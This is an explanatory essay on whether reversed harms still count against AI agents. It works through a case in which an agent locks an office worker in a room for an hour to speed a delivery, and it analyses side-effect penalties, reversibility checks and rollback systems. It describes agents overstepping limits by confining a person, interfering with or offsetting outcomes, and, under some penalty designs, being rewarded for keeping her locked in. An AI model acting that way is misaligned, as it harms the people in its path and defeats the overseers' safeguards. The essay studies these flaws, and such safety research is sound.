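# Can Harms That Are Later Undone Still Count Against an AI Agent's Actions?

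## The question and what it means to undo a harm

An AI agent is a program that acts on its own to finish a task, such as editing files, sending messages, booking tickets or steering a robot. Agents make mistakes, and many safety proposals sort their actions by whether the effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide the actions of software agents into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They suggest that an agent may take a fully restorable action first and tell its user afterwards, but should never take an irreversible one on its own authority. *Learning to Undo* (2025) presents learning agents that estimate how reversible a step is and roll back bad steps. In two test environments this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99 per cent, and the paper's conclusion recommends reversibility as an organising principle for safe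 agents.

A small case shows why it is hard to say whether reversibility is enough. An agent controls an office building's doors and delivery carts and has to move some equipment down a corridor by three o'clock. Ann works in a room off that corridor and keeps stepping out into the carts' path. At two the agent locks her in. At three, with the equipment in place, it lets her out. The lock works as before, the room is in order, and Ann is uninjured. Does anything still count against what the agent did?

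Most people would probably say yes. It is harder to say what, since anyone who inspects the building at five past three will find nothing wrong with it. Someone who thinks that nothing counts against the agent, or nothing that need trouble a safety engineer, could have any of three claims in mind:

- The no-harm claim: if someone has undone the effects of an action, the action harmed nobody.
- The cancelled-harm claim: the action did harm, but the harm stops counting against it once someone has undone it.
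- The threshold claim: undone harms may matter morally, but a safety test may ignore them because people can recover.

A person can reject any one of these claims without settling the other two. Whether the no-harm claim holds depends on what harm is. The cancelled-harm claim needs an argument about how the moral weight of an event can change after the event is over. It implies that Ann suffered harm between two and three, so nobody can consistently hold both claims about the same act, but refuting one does not establish the other.

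The threshold claim is about how to design a safety test. Someone could think that Ann's hour will always count against the agent and still want a test that checks only for damage that can't be repaired. Some people who design such tests hold a view of this kind, that a test is good enough if people can recover from the bad things the agent does. It is also possible to think that a harm stops counting once the agent has reversed it, but that a test shouldn't rely on this, because the test is run before the agent acts and the reversal may never happen.

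### Agents, states and side effects

Much of the formal work on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the standard set-up, in which time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its surroundings, and picks an action according to a rule called its policy. It then receives a numerical reward. One available action is to do nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

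A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task did not call for. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that has to cross a room quickly breaks a vase on the shortest path, and an agent that has to make an omelette breaks eggs. Neither change is reversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the agent could have walked round it in slightly more time, whereas an omelette requires breaking eggs. Locking Ann in is also a side effect, because the task called for equipment at the end of a corridor and confining her only made that quicker.

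### Harm, harming and wronging

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes suffering a harm from harming. To suffer a harm is to be in a certain state, and to harm someone is to bring that state about. A broken nose is a harm to the person who has it, no matter who or what broke it. If lightning had jammed Ann's door for an hour, she would have been in the same state, but nobody would have harmed her.

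The legal philosopher Feinberg draws a related distinction between harm in the ordinary sense, which an earthquake can cause, and harm in the usual legal sense, which requires a human being who invades the victim's interests. Read strictly, the legal definition excludes software agents as well as earthquakes, so any legal harm to Ann would have to come from the people who built or ran the agent. The ordinary sense is more useful for judging the agent's actions, because an action can put Ann in a harmed state whether or not a court could hold the actor responsible.

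Wronging a person means violating their right, and it need not leave them worse off. Suppose Ann had meant to stay at her desk all afternoon and never tried the door. The agent would still have taken away her freedom to leave. According to Chapman's (1991) summary in *Compensatory Justice*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that compensation can make up for a harm but not for a wrong, because a wrong shows disrespect for the victim as a moral agent. If Gaus is right, something would still count against the agent even if the no-harm claim were true of the locked-room case.

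Philosophers also distinguish pro tanto harm, which is harm in one respect, from overall harm, which is the net result of all the good and bad effects. Unruh's example is a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The bonus she earns for the goal may leave her better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a pro tanto harm. Likewise, if a ceiling panel had crashed into the corridor at half past two, Ann might have been better off behind the locked door, but her confinement would still have been a pro tanto harm. The distinction matters for undoing harm because some kinds of repair change only the overall balance. A large enough payment can leave Ann better off overall without removing the pro tanto harm of the hour she spent locked in.

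### Five things "undone" can mean

When people say that someone has undone a harm, they may mean at least five different things.

In the plainest sense, a harm is undone when the earlier state returns, as when an agent overwrites a file and then restores the old text from a saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi set strict conditions: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the party responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. Even then, a successful restoration can do damage. In their tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and restoring the whole file from the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four variants. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also erased a row that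 another user had added in the meantime.

A repair may instead put the victim where they would have been by now without the harm. The legal philosopher John Gardner calls this the status quo aliter and the situation before the event the status quo ante, a distinction Encarnacion takes up in *Two Standards of Repair*. If an injury makes someone miss a month of work and with it a promotion, giving her the old job back restores the status quo ante, but the status quo aliter would require the promotion. Gardner thinks that courts awarding damages for injuries aim at the status quo aliter, though lawyers often speak loosely of making it as if the wrong had never happened. Encarnacion points out that a return to the earlier position could in principle oblige victims to give up whatever they had gained since, which is the same problem as with the whole-file restoration. The two targets also differ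 in the locked-room case, because when the door opens Ann is back where she was at two but an hour behind where she would have been.

Sometimes neither kind of return is possible, and someone replaces the loss with an equivalent. Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, borrow an account of this from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. The replacement has to leave the victim as able to pursue the same ends as before. For example, if a storm surge kills a farmer's livestock, a fund can pay for new animals so that the farmer can go on farming. If a colleague finished the report Ann was writing, that would also be such a replacement, at least for the report.

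Someone may instead pay for the loss, in which case, in Goodin's scheme, the victim turns to other ends and comes out as well off overall. Page and Heyward's example is a person who has to abandon a valued occupation because of persistent drought and receives training for another. This case differs from the farmer's in whether the victim can carry on with the life they had, since the farmer may receive money too. Page and Heyward regard this second kind of payment as inferior, to be used only when replacement and repair are out of reach, and they think some losses, such as an ancestral burial site, may have no full compensation. A cash bonus for Ann would be this second kind of payment.

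Finally, the victim may forget. At three Ann takes a drug, and afterwards she remembers nothing that happened after two. Few people would call this repair, but it belongs on the list because it removes the last trace of the event that someone comparing before and after could have found.

Schemes for classifying software agents' actions tend to group replacement with payment. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call an action reversible if a further action exactly cancels its effect, as deleting a file cancels creating it. They call it compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves things in an acceptable condition. Their examples are a mistaken email, which the agent can follow with a correction, and a booked ticket, which it can cancel for a fee. In Waghmare and Sufi's version, the principal decides what is acceptable. The principal is the party whose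 authority and means of recovery the classification assesses, and need not be the person who bore the loss.

Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as an incomplete test. They warn that a compensable action can still cause serious harm, use up time or affect people before any compensation arrives, and they want severity judged separately. Their rules also would not count locking a door on someone as restorable, because changes to access and to physical things fall into a "hard to recover" class, for which the agent must ask permission every time.

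Which sense of "undo" we use makes a great difference to the three claims. The no-harm claim is most plausible when the victim ends up exactly where they would have been otherwise. It looks odd when the victim is paid, because payment for a loss implies that there was one.

### What could be reversed and what was reversed

A change is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, and reversed once someone has done so. Research on planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance, defines only reversibility. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the classical definition, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Nobody has to carry out that sequence, and it can be any length. If the agent had kept Ann locked in all night, or all year, locking her in would have counted as reversible the whole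 time, as long as the lock still worked. Later planning research replaced this yes-or-no notion with degrees of reversibility, but these still describe only what could happen.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make the same point by distinguishing categorical facts, which concern what actually happens, from modal facts, which concern what could or must happen. The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" is modal, so an agent can obey it without ever going back. One of their sample rewards gives the agent 1 for reaching its goal and −1 if it ever enters a state from which it cannot reach the initial one. Under that reward, an agent could deliver the equipment, leave Ann behind the door for good and still receive the full reward, as long as it remained able to open the door.

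They also prove that no ordinary reward function expresses a task of this kind in every environment, unless the task's reference to possibilities makes no difference to how the agent should behave. An ordinary reward depends only on what the agent encounters and does, not on what it could reach, which depends on how the environment works. This helps explain why designers who care about reversibility write special formulas for it.

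So the three claims need different evidence. The no-harm and cancelled-harm claims are about changes that someone has actually reversed. The threshold claim is about changes that people *can* reverse, and small differences in the situation often determine whether they can. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving, and then reopened it with the browser's restore command. Plain text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tried, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor didn't come back in any of the three. Whether the same action was reversible depended on the browser and the editor.

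### States and histories

Restoring a state does not remove what happened from the history. A state is how things stand at one moment, while a history, which reinforcement learning calls a trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions. Ann could come and go freely all afternoon or spend an hour of it behind a locked door, and the state at five past three could be the same either way. The histories would still differ, and nothing anyone did later would change that. Anyone defending the no-harm or cancelled-harm claim has to address this difference.

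Reinforcement learning has no difficulty in counting history. As Skalse and Abate set it out, the standard measure of how well an agent has done is its return, the sum of the rewards along the whole trajectory:

G(ξ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we divide Ann's afternoon into ten-minute steps and give the agent −1 for each step she spends behind a locked door and 0 otherwise, then without discounting the free afternoon scores 0 and the afternoon when she is locked in scores −6. With γ at 0.99 and the locking at step 1, the −6 becomes about −5.79. Opening the door stops the losses but doesn't recover them. A score that only compared the last state with the first would be 0 for both afternoons.

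A designer could make the totals equal by giving the agent 6 points when Ann is released. This would build the cancelled-harm claim into the reward. Without discounting, the agent would then be indifferent between locking her up for an hour and leaving her alone.

All this assumes that the state describes Ann and the door, but the designer chooses what the state includes. An ordinary reward depends only on the present state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) accepts that rewards could sensibly depend on the past too, but notes that this raises the question of whether the description of the state would also have to change. Suppose it does, and the state now includes a record of what has happened. Then "free" and "free after an hour locked in" are different states, and no action leads from the second back to the first. The more the state records, the fewer changes count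 as reversible, from nearly all of them down to none. Zhai and colleagues deliberately leave elapsed time out of the state, arguing that nobody can recover it and that it plays no part in deciding how far to roll back. That is reasonable for revising a half-finished job, but the lost hour may be most of what Ann is complaining about.

Theories of value also disagree about this. Under hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain, every moment counts, so any distress at half past two stays in the total whatever happens at three. Unruh holds that a harm is more severe the longer the suffering lasts, so the whole period matters, not just its end. Under theories that give weight to rights, what the agent did at two o'clock matters.

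On an end-state view, all that matters is how things turned out, such as whether the goods are with their owners or the file reads as it should. This view is hard to fault for objects. A file that went missing for an hour when nobody needed it is no worse for it, and Zhai and colleagues model their classes on database transactions, where files and records are what is at stake. But a person, unlike a file, lives through the time before the harm is undone.

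On other views, the history counts, but later events can change the significance of earlier ones, so a hardship that led to something worthwhile is less bad than the same hardship suffered for nothing. The cancelled-harm claim fits these views better than it fits an end-state view, because it also starts from the premise that the harm took place.

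## How side-effect penalties treat a change that is reversed

A designer who wants Ann's hour in the locked room to count against the agent has to choose a formula that penalises it. Between 2018 and 2020 researchers, several of them at the AI company DeepMind, developed a family of formulas for penalising side effects and tested them in small simulated worlds. Designers of safety checks for today's language-model agents have mostly used other approaches, but the older formulas are exact enough to calculate a penalty for that hour. The size of the penalty depends heavily on choices that look like minor technical details.

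### The two parts of a penalty

In the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives this total at every step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state with which we compare the actual one, and d measures the distance between the two. The designer sets β to determine how heavily that distance counts. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. An agent can therefore still break eggs to make an omelette, which it could not do if it were forbidden ever to make its starting state unreachable.

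Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The starting state is how things stood when the agent began work.
- The inaction baseline is how things would stand now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is how things would stand now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had done everything else as it did.

Ann has been locked in since two. At half past two, she is free under the first two baselines but locked in under the stepwise baseline, because the agent shut the door several steps ago and doing nothing at the latest step would not have opened it.

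The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase. So the designer projects both the actual state and the baseline forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compares the projections. Krakovna and colleagues call these projections inaction rollouts.

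For the deviation measure we first need a number for how easily an agent can get from one state x to another state y:

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The reachability discount γᵣ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state ten steps away has about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γᵣ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching the state, however many steps it takes.

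The simplest measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

This is reversibility written as a penalty. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state s in the set S of possible states, and averaging how much harder each has become to reach:

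d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

A room with two vases has four possible states, depending on which vases are whole. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of those states, so with γᵣ set to 1 the deviation from the starting state is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, and the deviation is 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions, and the measure is the average change in how well the agent could do at each:

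d = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

Vᵣ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal r, starting from s. The formula takes the absolute difference, so gains count as well as losses. The goals need not be related to what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing their jobs.

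### Interference and offsetting

A badly chosen baseline gives the agent an incentive to do things nobody wants. Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to bring out two of these unwanted behaviors.

The first is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt, and a hungry customer eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for crossing to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on its way. With the starting state as baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a deviation even though the customer ate it, so the agent can reduce its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

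In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays safe. The agent therefore scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting the points and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing its own work in this way to bring the world closer to the baseline is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because, one step after the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has nothing left to offset.

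The agents trained for 10,000 runs, or episodes, with each combination of baseline and measure. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one. In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either of the other baselines. Unreachability never led to interference, but only by accident, because the starting position was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and, as *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains, amounted to a penalty for moving.

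In the vase world, every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0, but undiscounted relative reachability did well if it counted only losses of reachability. Lifting a vase off the belt is reversible, so without discounting it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

A third world tested whether the agent would push a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, when a slightly longer route left the box movable. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, since the agent could not restore the starting arrangement after either route. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues recommended using either of these two measures with the stepwise baseline, which looked like the best general choice.

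### Ann's hour in numbers

To apply that recommendation to Ann, we can treat the room as a world with two states, free and locked. Only the agent can change the state, and it can switch in either direction in one step. With a reachability discount of 0.99, each state has a reachability of 1 from itself and 0.99 from the other.

When the agent locks the door, the actual state is locked and the stepwise baseline is free. The free state has become slightly harder to reach. The locked state has become easier to reach, which costs nothing under relative reachability. So the deviation is

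d = ½ [max(1 − 0.99, 0) + max(0.99 − 1, 0)] = 0.005

At the next step the agent waits, which is the same as doing nothing, so the baseline is now locked too and the deviation is 0. It stays 0 until the agent opens the door. The actual state is then free while the baseline is locked. The locked state has become harder to reach, so the deviation is 0.005 again. Inaction rollouts don't change these values, because nothing in the room changes by itself and every projected state is the same as the state it started from.

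The penalty for the whole episode is 0.01β. It would be the same if the agent held Ann overnight or for a year. If the agent never let her out, the penalty would be 0.005β.

The penalty leaves out the hour Ann spends locked in and, worse, gives the agent a reason not to let her out. Opening the door adds 0.005β to the penalty and brings no reward unless the task rewards Ann's release. Raising β doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose that locking the door is worth one extra point of task reward, and that β is 150, which lies within the range Krakovna and colleagues searched. The penalty is 0.75 points for locking Ann in and leaving her there, but 1.5 points for locking her in and letting her out again. The agent would therefore lock the door if it could leave her there, but not if it had to release her afterwards. The penalty deters both only when β is above 200.

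Discounting makes the problem slightly worse still. If later rewards and penalties count for less, an agent that must eventually release Ann does best to delay. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the penalty for opening the door is about 0.0047 if the agent opens it after six steps and 0.0018 if it waits a hundred.

If the baseline is instead the starting state or inaction, Ann is free throughout it, so the agent loses 0.005 for every step she is locked in and nothing for letting her out. With ten-minute steps, the penalty is 0.03 for her hour of confinement and 0.30 for ten hours. The agent now has a reason to open the door as soon as it can.

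For attainable utility, suppose the agent has one auxiliary goal per state. If a goal gives one point on arrival and nothing afterwards, each switch of the door raises the value of one goal by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01, so the deviation is 0.01. If a goal gives a point at every step the agent spends in the right state, the values are 100 and 99, and the deviation is 1. The penalty for the same act is a hundred times larger because the designer defined the goals differently. With either definition, waiting still adds no penalty under the stepwise baseline, and the total still doesn't depend on how long Ann waits.

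| Measure and baseline | Locking | Each further locked step | Unlocking | One hour, then released | Ten hours, then released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, stepwise | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relative reachability, starting state or inaction | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Unreachability, stepwise | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unreachability, starting state or inaction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
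| Attainable utility (goals pay once), stepwise | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attainable utility (goals pay once), starting state or inaction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

*Charges in the locked-room case before multiplying by β, with ten-minute steps and a reachability discount of 0.99.*

If the reachability discount is 1, every number in the table becomes 0, because each state is then fully reachable from the other. The agent receives no penalty under any baseline for a change it can reverse.

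So any penalty these formulas give a reversible change comes from the discount, which depends on how many steps it would take to undo the change. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a vase that the agent could mend. If mending takes a while, all the states with a whole vase are further off than if the agent had walked round it, and the penalty reflects that. In Ann's case, a door that is slow to reopen brings a larger penalty than one that opens at once. If the agent had to spend fifty steps fetching a key, the penalty for locking her in would rise from 0.005 to roughly 0.2, even if her confinement lasted no longer. Even the baselines that add a penalty for each step she is locked in are counting a small inconvenience to the agent each time.

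Krakovna (2018) acknowledged this limit from the start, writing in a plain-language summary of the work for *AI Safety* that we might care about some effects "even if they don't decrease future options" and leaving them to later research.

### Cleaning up

The stepwise baseline stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but it also removes the agent's reason to let Ann out. Both happen because the effects of each step become part of the baseline once the step is past. Krakovna, posting under a forum name, described this problem in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), and it changed her view of which baseline to use.

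In her main example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Inaction rollouts capture this risk, because the projection made when the agent opens the door includes a broken vase. But the agent is penalized for that projected breakage whether or not it then shuts the door. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing also includes a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it. In another of her examples, an agent accelerates towards its destination, after which doing nothing means continuing at the same speed. If there is a red light and a pedestrian ahead, the baseline already includes the collision, so the agent has no incentive to brake.

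So some offsetting is good. A follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes good offsetting from bad by the purpose of the task. The rescue was meant to save the vase, so undoing it defeats the task. Opening the front door was only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should undo it. By this test, opening Ann's door at three is clearly good offsetting, since confining her was never part of moving the equipment.

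No baseline makes this distinction by itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest going back to the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and letting the task reward rule out the bad kind. If the agent earns a point for every step in which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for rescuing it, the agent has no reason to break the vase afterwards.

That puts more work on whoever writes the task reward, and side-effect penalties were supposed to reduce that work. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of a cure for cancer, whose good consequences are the lives people go on to lead. Nobody could list all of those consequences in a reward function, and an agent with an inaction baseline has some incentive to cancel whatever the list leaves out. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and added that the longer an agent has been working, the less sense it makes to compare the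 world with one in which it never did anything. One could restart the comparison whenever the agent finishes a sub-task, but she called that ad hoc and thought there might be no elegant answer.

In the replies to her post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility, suggested replacing "do nothing" with a simple policy that does what would normally be done. A sensible default policy might well include opening doors with people behind them. But someone would have to write or train that policy, and it would then handle much of what the penalty was meant to handle.

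### Measuring at the end

The penalties described so far apply in full after every step. Later designs give more weight to the end of the episode, so a harm that is over by then counts for much less.

The 2020 paper starts from a question the earlier work had skipped, namely why side effects matter at all. Its answer is that we may want the agent to do other things in the same place later. A broken vase is bad because nobody can put flowers in it. So the agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks:

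r_aux = β · D(s_T) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s_T, s′_T)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and each task is to reach one particular state. Vᵢ is the value of that task when the agent starts from its actual state s_T. It is capped by how well a second, imaginary agent would do starting from the inaction baseline s′_T, so the agent gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared if it had done nothing. The factor D is 1 in the final state of the episode and 1 − γ in every earlier state, where γ is the usual discount factor.

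In Ann's case the sum is 0.995 when she is free and 0.99 when she is locked in, a difference of 0.005. Relative reachability gave the same figure, as expected, because Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods create the same incentives when chance plays no part. But with γ at 0.99, each locked step before the end has only a hundredth of the weight of the final step. Leaving aside β and the discounting of later rewards, the penalty for Ann's hour is 0.0003, while the penalty for ending the episode with her still locked in is 0.005. The agent would have to hold her for a hundred ten-minute steps, nearly seventeen hours, before the penalty for the time inside matched the penalty for failing to release her. If we accept that side effects matter because of what we may want done later, this weighting is right, but Ann's complaint is not about that.

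The same paper contains the clearest test of reversibility as a safety measure in this line of work. A reward for being able to return to the starting state is a special case of its future-tasks reward, with that return as the only future task. Krakovna and colleagues tested both rewards in four worlds where side effects were easy to cause, and counted how many the agent caused per episode. In the simplest world, the agent could reach its goal without doing anything irreversible, and the reversibility reward cut the count from 1 to 0. In the other three, the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin that then disappears, and the agent caused 1, 2 and 3 side effects with or without the reversibility reward. The future-tasks reward cut the count to 0 in every world where they could compute the reward exactly. In the largest world, they had to estimate it with a neural network,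 and the agent caused about one side effect per episode instead of three.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) measures side effects even later, after the episode ends. SafeLife is a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points by building or clearing patterns, while other, fragile patterns stand in its way. When the agent has finished, the simulation runs for another 1,000 steps. These steps are meant to let the environment settle, according to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020). The safety score compares the average layout of cells over those steps with the average layout in a run where the agent never acted. It does not measure what the agent disturbs during the episode itself.

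Some SafeLife patterns grow back after a disturbance and some do not. If an agent has to cross one or the other, Wainwright and Eckersley want it to choose a pattern that will regrow and "erase any signs of the agent's intrusion". This is sensible for dots on a grid, but the same scoring would give Ann's hour that afternoon no penalty as long as the door is open when the episode ends.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with a different and much simpler penalty. The agent loses a fixed amount λ when it changes a cell from its starting value, and a footnote adds that it regains λ if it restores the cell. In Ann's case, the agent would regain λ when it opened the door, so without discounting it would incur no net penalty for the hour she was shut in. This at least gives the agent a reason to let her out, which the stepwise baseline never does. However, the penalty had the usual fault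 of a starting-state baseline. Near cells that keep producing new life at random, the trained agent would destroy the source rather than let the board drift away from its starting state.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then tested the attainable utility penalty in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal. In 2021, Krakovna called SafeLife the most complex setting in which anyone had tried a side-effect penalty, but she still wanted to see one work for a robot crossing an ordinary room.

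### Reversibility checks and rollback in current agents

Computing exact reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is infeasible for an agent that sends emails and edits databases. Researchers still compare actions with a cautious default, however. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of weaker overseers. Most recent designs drop the penalty and check, before the agent acts, whether anyone could undo the action.

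*POLAR* does this with a hand-written table. For every tool that changes something, a human curator records how one could undo it, and a program searches the table for a sequence of steps that would cancel the proposed action. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
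- A step that merely compensates scores w(1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Locking Ann's door would pass easily, no matter how long the agent then kept her inside, because unlocking is the exact inverse of locking and a confident curator would score it near 1.

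*POLAR*'s trials used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six language models and 150 attempts for each pairing of model and domain. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 pairings. The gains were mostly in the airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, one of the larger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These figures measure whether the agent completed its tasks, and *POLAR* states that they don't measure how much harm the check prevented.

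Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools that language-model agents can call gives some idea of how often an action can be undone. Its draft labels class 333 of the tools as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they class only 31 as fully restorable and 115 as irreversible. These labels are uncertain. One author reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. He agreed with 75 and put 67 tools in a more serious class. If his review is more accurate than the draft labels, even fewer of the tools are fully restorable.

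Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their check would have triggered a request for permission. In 29 runs they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, and the check would have triggered a request before all 29 actions. A cruder rule, which only distinguishes reading from writing, would have done so before 18. The check's entire advantage came from treating web pages as a channel through which data could leak, not from judging what could be undone. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the check would have triggered 1,904 requests and the cruder rule 1,895. Saving copies of files beforehand, so that more actions counted as restorable, would have removed one of the check's 1,904 requests, along with 14 requests from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions.

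Other systems let the agent make mistakes and then return it to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves checkpoints of the agent's working memory and its environment, and restores them together. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for abandoning a failed approach, whose only input is the reason for giving up. Neither system undoes the history entirely, because the agent keeps a record of what went wrong. Without that record, it would be likely to repeat the mistake.

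A checkpoint can restore only what the system has saved, and most systems save very little. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. It distinguishes three kinds of rollback, which are correcting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. It found that the third was the rarest. Zhai and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory, where an agent can always roll back its own context and beliefs but can only partly roll back its changes to the world. They summarise a task by a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts work.

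## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

The account of harm that most philosophers start from compares Ann's afternoon with the one she would otherwise have had. Side-effect penalties and rollback systems are defined in terms of states, goals and tools, and none of them measures how the afternoon went for her.

This view is called the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. An event is overall harmful for someone if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world without that event than the event actually leaves them. The closest world is the one most like ours.

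This account compares how well off a person is after an act with how well off she would have been without it, not with how well off she was before. In one of Hanna's examples, a patient will die without a medicine that someone is bringing her, and a thief steals it on the way. The theft harms her because she would have lived if it hadn't happened, even though the thief takes nothing she already had.

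"Better off" can refer to a whole life or to a single time. The lifetime version compares the person's total well-being over their life in each world. The version for a particular time compares how well off the person is at that time, say half past two, in each world. An end-state comparison uses only the last moment of interest. These versions often give the same result when a harm is permanent, but they give different results when it ends.

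### Ann's hour as a sum

Suppose we can put a number on Ann's welfare, meaning how well things are going for her, in each of the ten hours from noon to ten at night. If the agent leaves the door alone, every hour is worth 10. If it locks her in, the hour from two to three is worth −5, because she is anxious and can't get anything done, and the other nine are still worth 10. The rest of her life is the same in both cases, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

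The free day adds up to 100 and the day with the locked hour to 85, so on the lifetime version the agent harmed Ann by 15. On an end-state comparison, the agent did not harm her, because the final hour is worth 10 on either day. On an hour-by-hour comparison, the harm is 15 between two and three and 0 at every other time.

On the lifetime version, then, the no-harm claim is false for Ann's hour. Someone could defend the claim by insisting on the end-state comparison, but that comparison would find no harm even in a much longer confinement. If the agent had locked her in at noon and let her out at nine, her total would have been −35 and the lifetime harm 135. The end-state harm would still be 0, because her last hour would be just as good.

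The −5 depends on an assumption about Ann's state of mind. If she worked contentedly through the hour and never tried the door, both days are worth 100 and the harm is 0 on every version, so only a possible wrong could count against the agent.

Hanna's account of pro tanto harm starts from a list by the philosopher Ben Bradley. An event is pro tanto harmful for someone if it is bad for them in itself, brings about something bad for them in itself, or prevents something good for them in itself. The locked hour is harmful in two of these ways, because it brings about 5 points' worth of distress and prevents an ordinary hour worth 10, which together make up the 15. Any bad things an event prevents count among its good effects in the calculation of overall harm.

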